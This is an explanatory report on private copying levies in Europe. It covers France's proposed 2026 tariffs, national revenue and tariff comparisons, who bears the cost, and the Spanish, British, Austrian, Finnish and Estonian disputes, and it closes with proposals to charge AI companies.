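The culture ministry supports including the cloud. Thomas Janicot, who heads its legal and international affairs department, defended the idea before the commission on 18 September 2026, according to Rees (2026) in *Copie privée*.

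### The proposal of November 2026

Rees (2026) reported on the news site L'Informé on 5 November 2026 that the levy could bring in about €100 million more a year from 2027. In *Smartphones, PC… la taxe Copie privée pourrait augmenter de 100 millions d'euros*, Rees attributed the increase to cloud copies and the new levy on computers. Schmid (2026) published the levy amounts the next day in *Et allez, encore une taxe*. They were lower than April's, especially for refurbished devices. All amounts below include VAT, which adds 20 percent to the April figures.

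| Device | Levy in 2026 | Proposal of April | Proposal of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laptop | none | €36.00 | €30.00 |
| New desktop | none | €28.80 | €24.00 |
| Refurbished laptop | none | €21.60 | €3.60 |
| Refurbished desktop | none | €17.28 | €3.00 |
| New phone, 512 gigabytes | €16.80 | €28.80 | €24.00 |
| New tablet, over 512 gigabytes | €16.80 | €31.20 | €26.40 |
| Refurbished phone, over 512 gigabytes | €10.08 | €17.28 | €2.76 |

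Before VAT, the levy on a new laptop would be €25, compared with €10.55 under the German agreement. In April, Le Guen estimated that computers would bring in €90 million a year and new phones an extra €50 million. The November rates for new computers are one sixth lower, which would reduce the computer estimate to about €75 million. Most of the extra money would therefore come from computers, which had never carried the levy in France.

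AFNUM's representative, Morabito, had called the April amounts exaggerated. She asked why the levy on a 512-gigabyte phone should rise by more than 71 percent while people were copying less. Van der Puyl answered that the harm had grown by 40 percent, the same figure as the effect of including the cloud. The disagreement over phones is therefore largely about whether to count cloud copies.

Varin, who represents companies that refurbish phones, complained that these phones had already carried a levy when new. He said the existing levy of €10.08 on a refurbished phone that sold for €250 was more than the seller's average margin. He wanted the commission to wait for a government study of how the levy affected his sector. The November proposal would largely address his complaint by cutting the levy on the largest refurbished phones by nearly three quarters.

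Consumer groups opposed the whole increase. Balbastre, of UFC-Que Choisir, told the commission in April that most people did not know the levy existed, and an official of the consumer protection authority agreed. Balbastre said that an increase this large would make the levy a public issue and that people would turn to foreign websites that do not charge it, a risk that Andrieu took seriously.

In September the association Que Choisir Ensemble called the levy "a tax from another age" that would make people pay more for something they did less and less. It also criticised the commission, in which the rightsholders who receive the money have the most influence over the amount. Musset (2026) reports in *Vos prochains smartphones, tablettes et ordinateurs devraient coûter bien plus cher* that manufacturers and consumer representatives reacted angrily to the November proposal.

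The commission had planned to adopt the new tariff by September 2026. The amounts were still proposals in early November, and no vote had been reported by the start of December. Rightsholders hold half of the seats other than the chairman's, so the chairman, Andrieu, may have to decide if manufacturers and consumer groups vote together. In April he told the commission to be realistic about the economy and asked those who found the amounts too high to show what was wrong with the calculation.

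## What levies cost and who pays

The increase that French rightsholders proposed in November 2026 would raise their levy income by about a third. Worldwide, levy income has hardly changed since 2017. Most revenue figures come from collecting societies, which receive the money, and most estimates of the cost come from the companies that pay it. Few independent researchers have measured either.

### About a billion euros a year

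*Private Copying Global Study 2020* (Wijminga, Margerard and colleagues, 2020) surveyed collecting societies for CISAC and two partner organisations. Private copying collections totalled €669 million in 2015, €1.44 billion in 2016, €1.00 billion in 2017 and €1.05 billion in 2018, including money from a few countries that pay from the state budget. The peak in 2016 reflects German and Austrian settlements for earlier years, mainly for phones and tablets. Germany and France collected about 60 percent of the money over the four years.

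An earlier surge in levy income followed the EU directive of 2001. Kretschmer (2011), in *Private Copying and Fair Compensation*, put the EU total at €173 million in 2001 and €568 million in 2004. It had fallen to €415 million by 2009, when blank discs were disappearing and companies were contesting levies on newer products. Britain's Intellectual Property Office commissioned the study, and a public research council supported it.

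The societies' surveys describe the trend since then in different ways. Wijminga and colleagues called it upward from 2007 to 2018, without adjusting for inflation. In 2026 CISAC stressed that income after inflation was close to its 2007 to 2010 level, and used this to answer the complaint that levies keep growing. But if levies compensate for copying, flat income shows restraint only if people copy as much as before. Copying has fallen in Finland, where surveys for the education and culture ministry counted 548 million privately copied files in 2012 and 188 million in 2023, a drop of two thirds. The Finnish figures appear in DIGITALEUROPE's *The 60-Year Copyright Levies Saga* (2024), which presents the device makers' case against levies.

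The levy on the same device varies widely across Europe. The table combines revenue and tariff figures from Wijminga and colleagues; the tariffs exclude VAT.

| Country | Revenue in 2018, € million | Revenue per inhabitant | Levy on a 32-gigabyte phone, 2019 | Levy on a computer, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 332.5 | €4.01 | €6.25 | €13.19 |
| France | 277.5 | €4.14 | €10.00 | none |
| Italy | 127.7 | €2.11 | €5.20 | €5.20 |
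| Spain | 40.4 | €0.87 | €1.10 | €5.45 |
| Netherlands | 33.5 | €1.94 | €4.70 | €2.60 |
| Hungary | 27.2 | €2.78 | €20.78 | none |
| Austria | 24.7 | €2.79 | €2.50 | €5.00 |
| Sweden | 5.5 | €0.54 | €9.07 | €7.56 |
| Denmark | 3.6 | €0.61 | none | none |

Hungary charged 19 times as much as Spain on the same phone. Italy had a levy on computers, but AFNUM said in April 2026 that Italy charges nothing on laptops. The tariff may have changed by then. AFNUM (2023) said that France accounted for a third of all European levies in 2021, which looks slightly high, since its share in 2018 was 27 percent.

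Levies still differ widely between countries. DIGITALEUROPE gives the levy on a 128-gigabyte phone as €3.25 in Spain and €15.50 in Portugal. The Dutch levy on a computer is €2.80 in 2026, according to SONT, the body that negotiates the Dutch rates. French rightsholders are asking for €25.

A high tariff does not guarantee high income, as Sweden shows. Companies often refuse to pay while they dispute a levy, and Kretschmer reported that in 2010 collecting societies in nine EU countries were claiming about €192 million in mobile phone levies that they might never receive. He also found that levy income per inhabitant in 2009 ranged from €0.02 in Romania to €2.60 in France, and concluded that differences in harm could not explain the variation. A copied song may well replace a cheaper sale in Romania than in France, but price differences are unlikely to account for a 130-fold gap.

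### How much of a levy the buyer pays

The importer pays the levy, but who bears the cost depends on pass-through, the share of the levy that is added to the price. Suppose a country buys 1 million phones a year at €500 each. Buyers want 2,000 fewer phones for every €1 the price rises, and sellers supply 3,000 fewer for every €1 less they keep per phone.

The country now introduces a levy of €10. If the price stayed at €500, sellers would keep €490 and supply 30,000 fewer phones, while buyers would want as many as before. The shortage pushes the price up until it reaches €506. At that price buyers want 12,000 fewer phones, and sellers, who keep €496, supply 12,000 fewer. Buyers therefore bear €6 of the levy and sellers €4, a pass-through of 60 percent. In general, with straight-line supply and demand,

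pass-through = s ÷ (s + d)

where s is the number of sales that sellers withdraw for each €1 they lose, and d the number that buyers give up for each €1 they pay. Here that is 3,000 ÷ 5,000. If manufacturers can easily sell their phones in other countries instead, s is large and buyers bear almost the whole levy. If buyers can easily order from a foreign website, d is large and domestic sellers bear most of it.

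A manufacturer that wants the same price everywhere can pass one country's levy on to buyers in others. Suppose it sells a million phones in each of ten countries, and only one has a levy of €10 per phone. It could leave its price alone and lose €10 million, or, if sales held up, recover the money by charging €1 more in all ten countries. Buyers in the nine countries without a levy would then pay €9 million of the €10 million.

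Kretschmer looked for such effects in April 2011 by comparing the lowest online prices of two Hewlett-Packard printers, Apple's iPod Touch and three tablet computers in 20 countries, some with levies and some without. Some of his figures are below. The last column shows the price minus VAT and the levy, calculated by his method.

| Product | Country | Levy | Price | Left for manufacturer and retailer |
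|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkjet printer | Germany | €12.00 | €68 | €47.06 |
| Inkjet printer | Netherlands | none | €70 | €58.82 |
| Laser printer | Germany | €40.00 | €174 | €112.61 |
| Laser printer | Netherlands | none | €141 | €118.49 |
| iPod Touch, 64 gigabytes | France | €15.00 | €353 | €282.61 |
| iPod Touch, 64 gigabytes | Netherlands | none | €349 | €293.28 |
| iPod Touch, 64 gigabytes | Germany | none | €299 | €251.26 |

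The German inkjet cost no more than the Dutch one, so the manufacturer or the retailer seems to have absorbed the levy. Kretschmer concluded that strong competition made this typical of printers. But the laser printer he compared cost €33 more in Germany than in the Netherlands, which suggests that buyers paid most of the €40 levy.

Kretschmer concluded that Apple could pass on the full cost of the levy for the iPod, because the correlation between the price and the sum of levy and VAT was 0.84, against 0.29 for the inkjet. (A correlation of 1 means that two figures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no such relationship.) But VAT is a percentage of the price, so it was automatically higher where Apple charged more, and it was much larger than the levy. His figures give a correlation of only about 0.47 between the iPod's price and the levy alone, and 0.2 without Sweden, which had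 both the highest price and the highest levy. The levy also can't explain all the price differences in the table, where the French iPod cost €4 more than the Dutch one and €54 more than the German one, although neither of those carried a levy.

Kretschmer's more cautious conclusion holds up better. Many devices seemed to have a common European price range regardless of levies, except in Scandinavia, where people paid more. Levies also didn't seem to delay new products. Germany had the highest potential levy on tablets, €12.15, and Apple launched both of its iPads there on the same day as in Britain, which had no levy.

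Researchers cannot isolate a levy's effect by comparing prices across countries in a single month, because the countries differ in other ways too. A better test would track prices before and after a levy changes. If France introduces its laptop levy, researchers could compare how much laptop prices changed there and in a country whose levy stayed the same.

Pass-through also matters to the legal case for levies, because the Court of Justice lets countries charge sellers on the assumption that sellers can pass the cost on to the people who copy. If the manufacturer absorbs the levy, its shareholders, rather than the people who copy, compensate the songwriters. Device makers cannot count the same €10 as a cost both to consumers and to themselves.

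### Escaped levies and unclaimed refunds

A buyer who orders from abroad may avoid the levy. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled on a German company, Opus, that sold blank media to Dutch customers. It held that the country where the buyers live must ensure that rightsholders receive compensation, even if the seller is based elsewhere in the EU. Wijminga and colleagues explain that such a seller now counts as the importer, but concede that societies still struggle to collect from online marketplaces in Asia and America.

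The incentive to buy abroad is strongest when the levy is large relative to the price. In 2019, Hungary charged €10.93 on a 16-gigabyte USB stick, more than the stick itself could cost before the levy. The median among countries with a fixed levy on USB sticks was €0.60. Wijminga and colleagues note that a percentage levy avoids this problem because it falls with the price. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, warned in a parliamentary question that online sellers who avoid the levy put domestic shops at a disadvantage. Neither the societies nor DIGITALEUROPE gives a figure for the lost income.

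Some buyers pay levies they do not owe. DIGITALEUROPE says in one part of a report that refunds to businesses in France in 2020 came to 0.7 percent of what they should have received, but in another that 0.7 percent of all the levies Copie France collected was refunded. The second claim implies a higher refund rate. If businesses had paid a fifth of all levies, for example, they would have got back 3.5 percent of what they were owed.

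Alaoui and colleagues estimate that only about 7 percent of professional phones escaped the levy. That is ten times DIGITALEUROPE's figure, but it counts exemptions as well as refunds, and it still means that most businesses paid. The deputy Latombe noted in *Conditions de remboursement ou d'exonération de la RCP* that the share was this low even though the exemption and refund schemes had grown since 2015.

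DIGITALEUROPE gives refund rates of 18 percent for Spain, 4 percent for Italy and 2.8 percent for Belgium in 2020. Spain also lets businesses apply for an exemption in advance, but only 740 had obtained one by 2024.

The levies are small for each company, which may explain why so few apply for refunds. DIGITALEUROPE calculates that a German company with 249 employees pays €5,084 in levies on its phones, computers, printers and other equipment. That is about €20 per employee, paid once for each set of equipment rather than every year. Claiming a refund would cost more than it returned if the paperwork took an hour per employee.

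### From the levy to the creator

Companies that pay the levy also have administrative costs, which come on top of what the societies deduct and don't appear in the societies' accounts. In Greece, according to DIGITALEUROPE, a company that sells several kinds of device may get up to 72 invoices a quarter from 18 societies.

DIGITALEUROPE also claims that administration costs more than the levy raises, citing a study by the Austrian Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses. Its example is a €2.50 phone levy that costs companies an average of €11 and 13 minutes of work "per incident". The €11 is roughly what 13 minutes of staff time would cost at €50 an hour. That would exceed the levy if an incident were the sale of one phone, but an importer can report thousands of phones at once. Austrian levies raised €24.7 million in 2018, so for the claim to hold, companies and collecting societies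 would have had to spend more than that on administration that year.

A 2010 study by the economist José Luis Ferreira for Hewlett-Packard estimated that European levy systems waste 51.2 percent of every euro they collect. Kretschmer reports the figure but warns that many studies of levies favour whoever paid for them. He lists studies done for Nokia, an alliance of technology companies and the authors' societies.

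Digital Poland, an industry association that opposes a broader levy, said that nearly 1.7 billion zlotys (roughly €400 million) meant for Polish creators went unpaid from 2019 to 2023, Poland Insight (2026) reports. Most of this money must have come from other royalties, such as those for broadcasts and concerts, because levies raise too little. Poland's entire levy income in 2018 was €1.7 million, and CISAC estimates that even a fully working system there would raise only about €40 million a year.

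Social and cultural funds receive a large share of levy revenue in many countries. By law the share is 50 percent in Austria, 33 percent in Denmark, 25 percent in France and 20 percent in Spain. CISAC counts this among the benefits of levies because the money pays for festivals, training and artists' pensions, but it also leaves less for individual creators. If collecting societies keep 10 percent for their costs, performers as a group receive about €17 of every €100 in French music levies.

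How much this matters to a creator depends on what else they earn. Kretschmer reproduces the 2009 accounts of six Belgian songwriters, which the artists' lobby group Younison collected. The most successful had sold 650,000 albums and received €582 from levies, out of €164,497 in authors' royalties. Levies made up between 0.19 and 0.65 percent of each songwriter's royalties. Kretschmer concluded that such payments were unlikely to affect anyone's decision to write music. But the six may not be typical, because levies made up 4 percent of the total income of their collecting society, SABAM.

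French performers depend on levies much more. Adami, the performers' society, reports in its *Rapport d'activité 2022* that 86 percent of its collections came from private copying and from the fixed payments that broadcasters and venues make for playing recordings. Private copying alone accounted for about half or more. These are shares of Adami's collections, not of performers' income, which also includes fees for concerts and film work that usually go to performers directly. CISAC puts private copying at €379 million a year, or 3 percent of its member authors' societies' worldwide collections.

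### Do buyers pay twice?

DIGITALEUROPE argues that people who pay for streaming subscriptions pay again through the levy when they buy a phone. This was partly true in the Netherlands, where the levy calculation included songs and films downloaded within streaming apps. DIGITALEUROPE reports that the rates fell after Dutch courts ruled against counting these downloads, and the Court of Justice has since held that they are not private copies.

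Guez of Copie France, which represents rightsholders, told the French tariff commission in March 2023 that the levy calculation excluded services such as Deezer and Spotify, according to minutes published by the French Ministry of Culture (2023). On that account, streaming does not increase the levy, but someone who only streams still pays €16.80 on a new 512-gigabyte phone. That buyer is helping to pay for copies that other people make, rather than paying twice for the same copy.

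Buyers of downloads and CDs have a better case. Kretschmer draws on the economist Hal Varian, who showed that a seller can include a charge for copying in the original price. If a listener would pay €1.00 for a song that plays only on a computer and €1.20 for one they can also copy to a phone, a seller who allows copying can charge €1.20, and the extra €0.20 already pays for the copy. Ferreira compared this to the electric light bulb, which made books more valuable by letting people read in bed, yet nobody thought bulb makers should compensate publishers.

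The consultancy EconLaw reached the opposite conclusion in a study for the authors' societies. It argued that copying makes both music and devices more valuable, and that without a levy the gain goes entirely to consumers and device makers. EconLaw overlooked the higher price that record companies can charge for music that people can copy. But Varian's argument, which works well when people copy their own purchases, works less well when one purchase supplies many people. If ten friends copy one album, the label would have to charge the buyer for all ten, and it does not know which buyers will share that widely.

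Under EU law, permission to copy has no effect where the law already allows copying, so a levy can be due even if the purchase price included that permission. An economist may see this as paying twice, though a court would not. Kretschmer would treat ordinary copying of one's own purchases as harmless and reserve levies for broader rights, such as sharing files.

Some buyers also pay more than one levy on equipment they use together. Digital Poland gives the examples of a phone and its memory card, and a computer and an external drive. A second levy is justified if people make extra copies on the second device, but the case for it is much weaker if they only move the same songs from one device to the other.

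### The burden on households

The societies and the device makers both publish figures for a typical household. CISAC's 2026 study gives a median across countries of €3.19 per person a year for a family of four with many devices, and €1.14 for an elderly couple with few. It concludes that complaints about the burden are "largely unfounded". DIGITALEUROPE adds up the levies on 14 devices and gives a total of €147.60 for a German household of four and €131.60 for a French one. A family would normally replace those devices over several years, so these totals are not annual.

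To make the figures roughly comparable, the table assumes that each of DIGITALEUROPE's devices lasts four years. The next two columns come from the societies' 2020 study, which compared a family that replaces its phones and laptops regularly with a couple who share one computer and still burn discs.

| Country | DIGITALEUROPE's household, per person a year | Family with many devices, per person a year | Couple with few devices, per person a year | Actual revenue per inhabitant, 2018 |
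|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €9.23 | €16.82 | €8.87 | €4.01 |
| France | €8.23 | €13.40 | €16.10 | €4.14 |
| Italy | €4.71 | €16.60 | €9.27 | €2.11 |
| Spain | €2.84 | €4.84 | €4.00 | €0.87 |
| Netherlands | €2.05 | €4.63 | €2.46 | €1.94 |

On this assumption, the societies' 2020 estimates are higher than their opponents'. Actual revenue is the most reliable guide to what people pay. It includes levies on businesses, so the average person paid less than €5 a year even in France and Germany. CISAC is right that the burden is small, but its median doesn't show how high levies are in the countries that charge the most. The corresponding median in the 2020 study was more than twice as high, at €6.79. Different assumptions about what households buy may explain much of the difference.

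Finland has no device levy, but its taxpayers pay rightsholders through the state budget. In 2018 they paid €11 million, or €1.99 per inhabitant, slightly more than the Dutch levy raised. The government has since halved the payment. DIGITALEUROPE lists the cost to a Finnish household as €0 because there is no levy, so its figure omits what households pay through taxes.

People who buy cheap devices pay proportionally more under a fixed levy. The proposed French levy of €30 on a new laptop, including VAT, would be 10 percent of the price of a €300 machine and 2 percent of that of a €1,500 one. A fixed levy also takes a larger share of a low income. At the societies' estimate of €13.40 per person in France, a family of four would pay €53.60 a year, which is 0.21 percent of an income of €25,000 and 0.05 percent of an income of €100,000. Even if the richer family bought twice as many devices,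 it would pay half as large a share of its income as the poorer family.

The levy is therefore regressive, meaning it takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, although the sums are small. Comparing the societies' two households does not test this, because they differ in the devices they own, not in income. People who own fewer devices do not always pay less. In the 2020 study, the French couple paid more per person than the family because the couple still bought blank discs.

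Basing the levy on storage, as France does for phones, reduces the burden on cheaper phones to the extent that they have less memory. Charging a percentage of the price would make the levy proportional for every phone. But someone who bought a more expensive phone for its better camera would then pay more than someone who copied the same songs onto a cheaper one.

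## Why levies lost public support and what replaced them

Levies cost the average person less than €5 a year even in France and Germany, yet more than a million Spaniards signed a petition against theirs. British ministers legalised only a narrow form of private copying because they wanted to avoid a levy. Finland paid rightsholders from the state budget instead, and Spain did the same for five years. Both governments paid much less than rightsholders thought fair, and the EU's highest court found the Spanish scheme unlawful.

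### Spain abolishes its levy

Spain had imposed a levy on recording equipment since the late 1980s. A 2006 law extended the levy to digital products, and in 2008 ministers set the amounts, including €1.10 for a phone that played music, €3.15 for a music player and €12 for an external hard drive. Buyers got no new freedom to copy in return, and the 2006 law narrowed the private copying exception to works that people had accessed lawfully.

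The campaign against the levy, which Spaniards called the "canon digital", began before ministers had set these amounts. Internet users' groups, consumer organisations and electronics companies formed an alliance called Todos contra el canon (Everyone against the levy), which ran the petition. In December 2007 the Senate voted to abolish the levy, but the lower house reversed the vote. The conservative People's Party, then in opposition, promised to abolish the levy.

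Many Spaniards also disliked SGAE, the authors' society that had sued Padawan. It was known for demanding royalties from hairdressers who played music and for sending inspectors to weddings. In July 2011 police searched its Madrid headquarters and detained several people, including senior managers, on suspicion of diverting the society's money to private companies. No court had convicted anyone when the People's Party took office that December, but the affair had made SGAE a poor advocate for the levy.

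The new government abolished the levy within days, in a decree of emergency measures to reduce the public deficit. From 2012 the culture minister set a yearly payment from the state budget, which was supposed to reflect the harm from copying but also had to fit within that year's budget limits. Rightsholders' income fell from about €115 million in 2011 to €5 million a year, a 96 percent cut that did not reflect a comparable fall in copying.

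### The EGEDA ruling and the levy's return

In February 2013 the film producers' society EGEDA and two other societies asked Spain's Supreme Court to annul the scheme. They argued that the people who copy should pay, not taxpayers in general, and that the scheme did not guarantee fair compensation. The Supreme Court referred both questions to the EU Court of Justice.

In *EGEDA v Estado* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a country may pay compensation from its budget, provided that rightsholders actually receive it. But it rejected Spain's scheme, which paid compensation out of general revenue, including companies' taxes, and gave companies no way to claim an exemption or refund. Only natural persons may make private copies under the directive, so companies must not end up bearing the cost. If companies paid a fifth of Spain's taxes, they would have contributed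 €1 million of the €5 million in compensation.

Businesses often pay device levies too, because few of them obtain refunds. But a government can refund the charge on a particular phone, whereas it would be hard to calculate a company's share of one item in the national budget. A tax that only individuals paid, with its revenue reserved for compensation, might resolve the court's objection.

The court did not answer the second question, whether a payment capped by the annual budget can be fair. So it never ruled on the cut from €115 million to €5 million, which had hurt rightsholders most.

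Mariscal (2016), in *EGEDA et al. against private copying levy, Supreme Court of Spain*, reports that the Supreme Court annulled some of the scheme's rules that November. In the summer of 2017 the People's Party, still in government, brought back the levy it had abolished. The levy was again €1.10 on a phone and was now €5.45 on a computer. Public bodies were exempt automatically, and companies could apply for a certificate of exemption. The levy raised €40.4 million in 2018, about a third of what rightsholders had received in 2011. The new version did not provoke protests on the earlier scale.

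### Britain's exception without a levy

In 2011 it was still illegal in Britain to copy a purchased CD to a music player. Ian Hargreaves, a professor whom the government had asked to review intellectual property law, recommended legalising such copies without a levy, and the government did so on 1 October 2014. People could then copy works they owned for their own use, including to the cloud, but could not copy borrowed or streamed works or give copies to their families. If they sold the original, they had to destroy their copies.

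The EU directive requires compensation once the harm from an exception is more than minimal, so ministers kept the exception narrow to avoid a levy. They thought people would see a levy as "akin to a tax" on something that people believed was legal or ought to be.

The government based its case on two economic claims. The first was that copying harms rightsholders only if it replaces the sale of a second copy. If 100 people buy an album for £10 and copy it to their phones, but only two of them would otherwise have bought it twice, the loss is £20. The second claim was pricing-in, Varian's argument that sellers already charge more for works that buyers can copy. An extra 20 pence on each of the 100 albums would have earned the label the £20 back.

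The Musicians' Union, the songwriters' academy BASCA and the industry group UK Music challenged the exception in the High Court of Justice (2015). They argued that harm should include a licence fee for every copy, whether or not the copy replaced a sale. In June 2015, Mr Justice Green ruled that the government was entitled to count only lost sales and that pricing-in was a rational theory. He also rejected claims that ministers had decided before consulting the public and that the exception was unlawful state aid to technology companies. Officials expected those companies to gain about £258 million from it over ten years.

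The government lost because its evidence was too weak. It had to show not only that pricing-in occurs, but that it left little or no harm. Green explained that if higher prices made up for 60 percent of the harm, the other 40 percent might still be too much. The government's research had found some pricing-in for books and films but had not measured how much harm remained. For music, a comparison of CDs and downloads suggested the opposite of what the theory predicted.

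Officials had also overlooked recordings sold before digital copying existed. The claimants cited Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, released in 1973, when no record company could have charged extra for copies buyers would make decades later. The government had never explained what it meant by minimal harm.

Green's ruling left the government free to look for better evidence, repeal the exception or introduce compensation, so it did not require a levy. He added that even a large total might count as minimal harm if it consisted of many trivial payments, because a complex system to distribute them could be disproportionate. On that reasoning, the €20 or less that half of SACEM's recipients get in France might not justify a levy.

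In July 2015 the judge quashed the exception, but only for the future. UK Human Rights Blog's *Copying for private use* (2015) explains that he refused to decide whether copies made since the previous October had become unlawful, because the people who made them were not before the court. He also thought the meaning of "harm" was uncertain enough to refer to the Court of Justice, but saw no point in doing so once he had quashed the exception on other grounds. Ministers did not try to reintroduce it. Copying a CD to a phone is illegal again in Britain, and rightsholders get nothing for it. Some of them now want a device levy called the Smart Fund.

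### Austria's hard-disk levy

Austria had a similar dispute but kept its levy. In 2010 the society Austro-Mechana began claiming payment for computer hard disks, and Hewlett-Packard took the matter to court. Electronics retailers campaigned against the "Festplattenabgabe" (hard-disk levy) and artists' groups for it. In 2013 the Austrian Supreme Court accepted that hard disks could be subject to the levy.

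In 2015 Austria's Parliament confirmed that the levy applied to all kinds of storage media, but set a guideline of €29 million for its yearly income, or a little over €3 per person. This addressed a common fear about extending the levy, because when the total is fixed, charging more kinds of device mainly spreads the cost. The list of devices has kept growing, and DIGITALEUROPE complains that Austria recently added virtual reality glasses and toys with built-in memory without evidence that anyone uses them for private copying.

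### Finland's state payment

Finland dropped its levy in 2015 more for practical reasons than because of public protest. *New system for compensating private copying* (Alén-Savikko, 2015) describes a system that could not keep up with technology. The government had to name each type of device by decree, and the levy's income was falling. Income was less than €5 million in 2014, according to *Future proof and technology neutral legislation for private copying levies*, a paper by the Finnish technology industry association Teknologiateollisuus.

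The state initially paid €11 million a year, more than twice what the levy had raised. An independent research body would measure private copying, and an advisory board with members from all sides would oversee the research. Parliament also told the government to prepare a device levy in case the budget failed to provide fair compensation.

The payment stayed at €11 million for ten years, while copying nearly halved. The table shows the payment per copied file, using file counts from the ministry's surveys as reproduced by DIGITALEUROPE.

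| Year | State payment | Files copied | Payment per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | €11 million | 359 million | 3.1 cents |
| 2019 | €11 million | 275 million | 4.0 cents |
| 2023 | €11 million | 188 million | 5.9 cents |

In 2024 the Finnish government decided to halve the payment to €5.5 million, starting in 2025. At the 2023 level of copying, this is 2.9 cents per file, close to the 2015 figure without adjusting for inflation. Kopiosto, a society that distributes part of the money, gives about 2.5 cents in *Compensation for private copying*. It also points out that the payment's real value has fallen sharply over the years.

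CISAC and other creators' organisations called the cut "harmful and destructive", according to Complete Music Update's *Finland slashes private copying compensation, sparking creative industries backlash* (2024). They said €5.5 million was too little to share among authors, performers, producers and publishers in music, film, text and visual art. The money also supported about 140 films and works of media art a year. FiCom (2024), which represents telecoms companies, thought €5.5 million was if anything rather high.

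The government can reasonably defend the new amount by pointing to the fall in copying. But if it had followed the surveys, the payment would have declined gradually from 2017, when research was first supposed to guide the amount. Rightsholders had long warned that a sum in the state budget depends on politics as much as on copying, and the sudden cut supports that warning.

Finland's system may also be unlawful, since companies contribute to the budget there too. According to Kopiosto's *Active advocacy work to update the Copyright Act*, a report by Kristiina Harenko for the education and culture ministry concluded that the system violates EU law and called for swift reform. Finland has not yet begun the reform.

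Estonia shows how hard it can be to replace a levy with public money. *The copyright directive precludes fair compensation due to authors for private copying* (2016), a Court of Justice press release, listed Estonia among the countries that financed compensation from their budgets. Estonia now charges a fee on devices, and on 1 December 2026 Daily Baltic's *Pakosta sends plan to raise private-copying fee despite calling system unfair* (2026) reported a plan to raise it from €3.50 to €6 on a smartphone. Liisa Pakosta, the minister responsible, considers the system unfair to both authors and businesses, and said only direct state funding could satisfy both sides but the budget had no money for it. Businesses have asked the prime minister to reform the system before raising the fee.

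### Other ways to pay

DIGITALEUROPE proposes three alternatives besides state funding. The first is to abolish the private copying exception and have people pay rightsholders for each copy. A blockchain (a shared digital ledger) would record copies and trigger payments. This would charge only people who copy, but software would have to report what they copied at home, which is the intrusion German judges refused to allow in 1964. Direct licensing works better where a company already controls the copies, as streaming services do with offline songs.

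The second is a yearly contribution from each household. Raising €1 billion from the EU's 198 million households would require about €5 a year from each. Companies would pay nothing, which should satisfy the Court of Justice, and governments could exempt poor households, which they cannot do with a device levy. However, households that copy nothing would still pay, and a yearly bill is easier to notice than a few euros in the price of a phone.

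The third is a fee on works that people may legally copy, collected when they buy them, like value added tax. Someone who bought no music or films would pay nothing. But people also copy television broadcasts and CDs borrowed from libraries or friends, and those copies involve no purchase on which to charge a fee. Sales of downloads and discs have also shrunk as people moved to streaming, so the fee on each would have to be high to raise much money.

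Vitorino (2013), a former EU commissioner whom the European Commission asked to mediate between the industries, considered proposals to replace hardware levies but preferred to reform the levies. He recommended that shops rather than manufacturers pay them, and that shops show customers the amount.

### Do buyers know about levies, and do they approve?

Few surveys ask buyers directly about levies. DIGITALEUROPE asserts that most European consumers do not know they pay levies, but cites no survey. The French consumer representative Balbastre told the tariff commission the same about French consumers. In 2011, Kretschmer described levy systems as "little understood", although 22 of the EU's 27 members had one.

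The evidence on what people think about copying is better. According to the High Court judgment, a 2009 British survey for the watchdog Consumer Focus found that 85 percent believed it was already legal to copy a CD or DVD to a portable device, and 91 percent thought it should be. People with these views might well reject a levy if someone explained it to them, but the figures do not measure that.

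### What makes a levy unpopular

A charge that people notice meets more resistance than one hidden in a price. GEMA's yearly licence failed, for example, while the German levy on recorders, which was included in the price, succeeded. But Canada's "iPod tax" and the British plan of the 1980s were defeated before they came into force, so people were objecting to a political proposal rather than to a charge they had seen in a shop. In Germany, collecting societies and manufacturers negotiate the amounts between themselves, which gives voters little to object to. In Spain, ministers set the amounts by official order after a long public fight. French shops have had to tell buyers the amount of the levy since 2014, yet few people seem to have noticed it. The plan to put a levy on computers has attracted far more attention.

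Every levy charges people who do not copy, so that alone cannot explain why Spain abolished its levy and Germany did not. The complaint that non-copiers pay has become stronger as copying has declined. The Ministry of Education and Culture's *Volume of private copying still decreasing in Finland* (2024) counted 709,000 people aged 15 to 79 who had copied music or video, roughly one in six. Yet Finland makes even more non-copiers pay, since all taxpayers contribute, and the loudest protests there came from creators who wanted more money. Taxpayers may not notice €11 million in a national budget, whereas phone buyers can notice a levy once someone points it out.

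Levies are also hard to defend when buyers feel they get nothing in return. The German levy of 1965 replaced a yearly fee and settled that home taping was legal, whereas the Spanish law of 2006 charged for more devices and permitted less copying. If most people already believe they may copy what they own, as the British survey found, a levy gives them only a right they think they already have. But the German levy on computers has lasted since 2014, even though it gave buyers no new freedom.

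Distrust of the recipients made the Spanish levy harder to defend, but more than a million people had already signed the petition when the police searched SGAE's offices. In Germany, GEMA's charges for nightclubs provoked large protests in 2012, but the device levy survived. In Poland, the opinion article *Chińczycy biją brawo Cienkowskiej. Polacy zapłacą więcej* in Telepolis objects that a broader levy could cost consumers another 200 million zlotys a year (about €47 million). It also objects that the culture ministry itself has reservations about the societies that would receive the money. Distrust probably damages support for a levy most when a government is asking people to pay more.

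Opponents almost always call a levy a tax. In August 2026, a headline for Interia Biznes' report *Opłata reprograficzna do zmiany?* called the Polish levy a "smartphone tax". Poland's human rights ombudsman wants the culture minister to review that levy and perhaps lower it. The label alone is not enough to defeat a levy. French journalists regularly write of the "taxe copie privée", yet France has kept its levy since 1985. In Canada the label worked because the Conservatives could apply it, shortly before an election, to a new charge that their opponents supported.

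## Proposals to charge AI companies or internet users, 2023 to 2026

Most people who have proposed a levy for generative AI would impose it on AI companies, which are easy to find, rather than on phones and computers. Pasquale and Sun cite the American royalty on digital audio recorders as a precedent, but they rule out a charge per device because the AI supply chain is too complex. A chatbot may run in a data centre abroad even when its user has a cheap phone, so the phone's price or storage is a poor guide to how much AI its owner uses.

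A device levy would also not narrow the price gap between human and machine-made work, which is an aim of some proposals. If a levy adds €10 to the price of a laptop, a novelist who writes on it pays as much as a company that uses it to generate novels. A charge on sales of AI services would fall only on the company.

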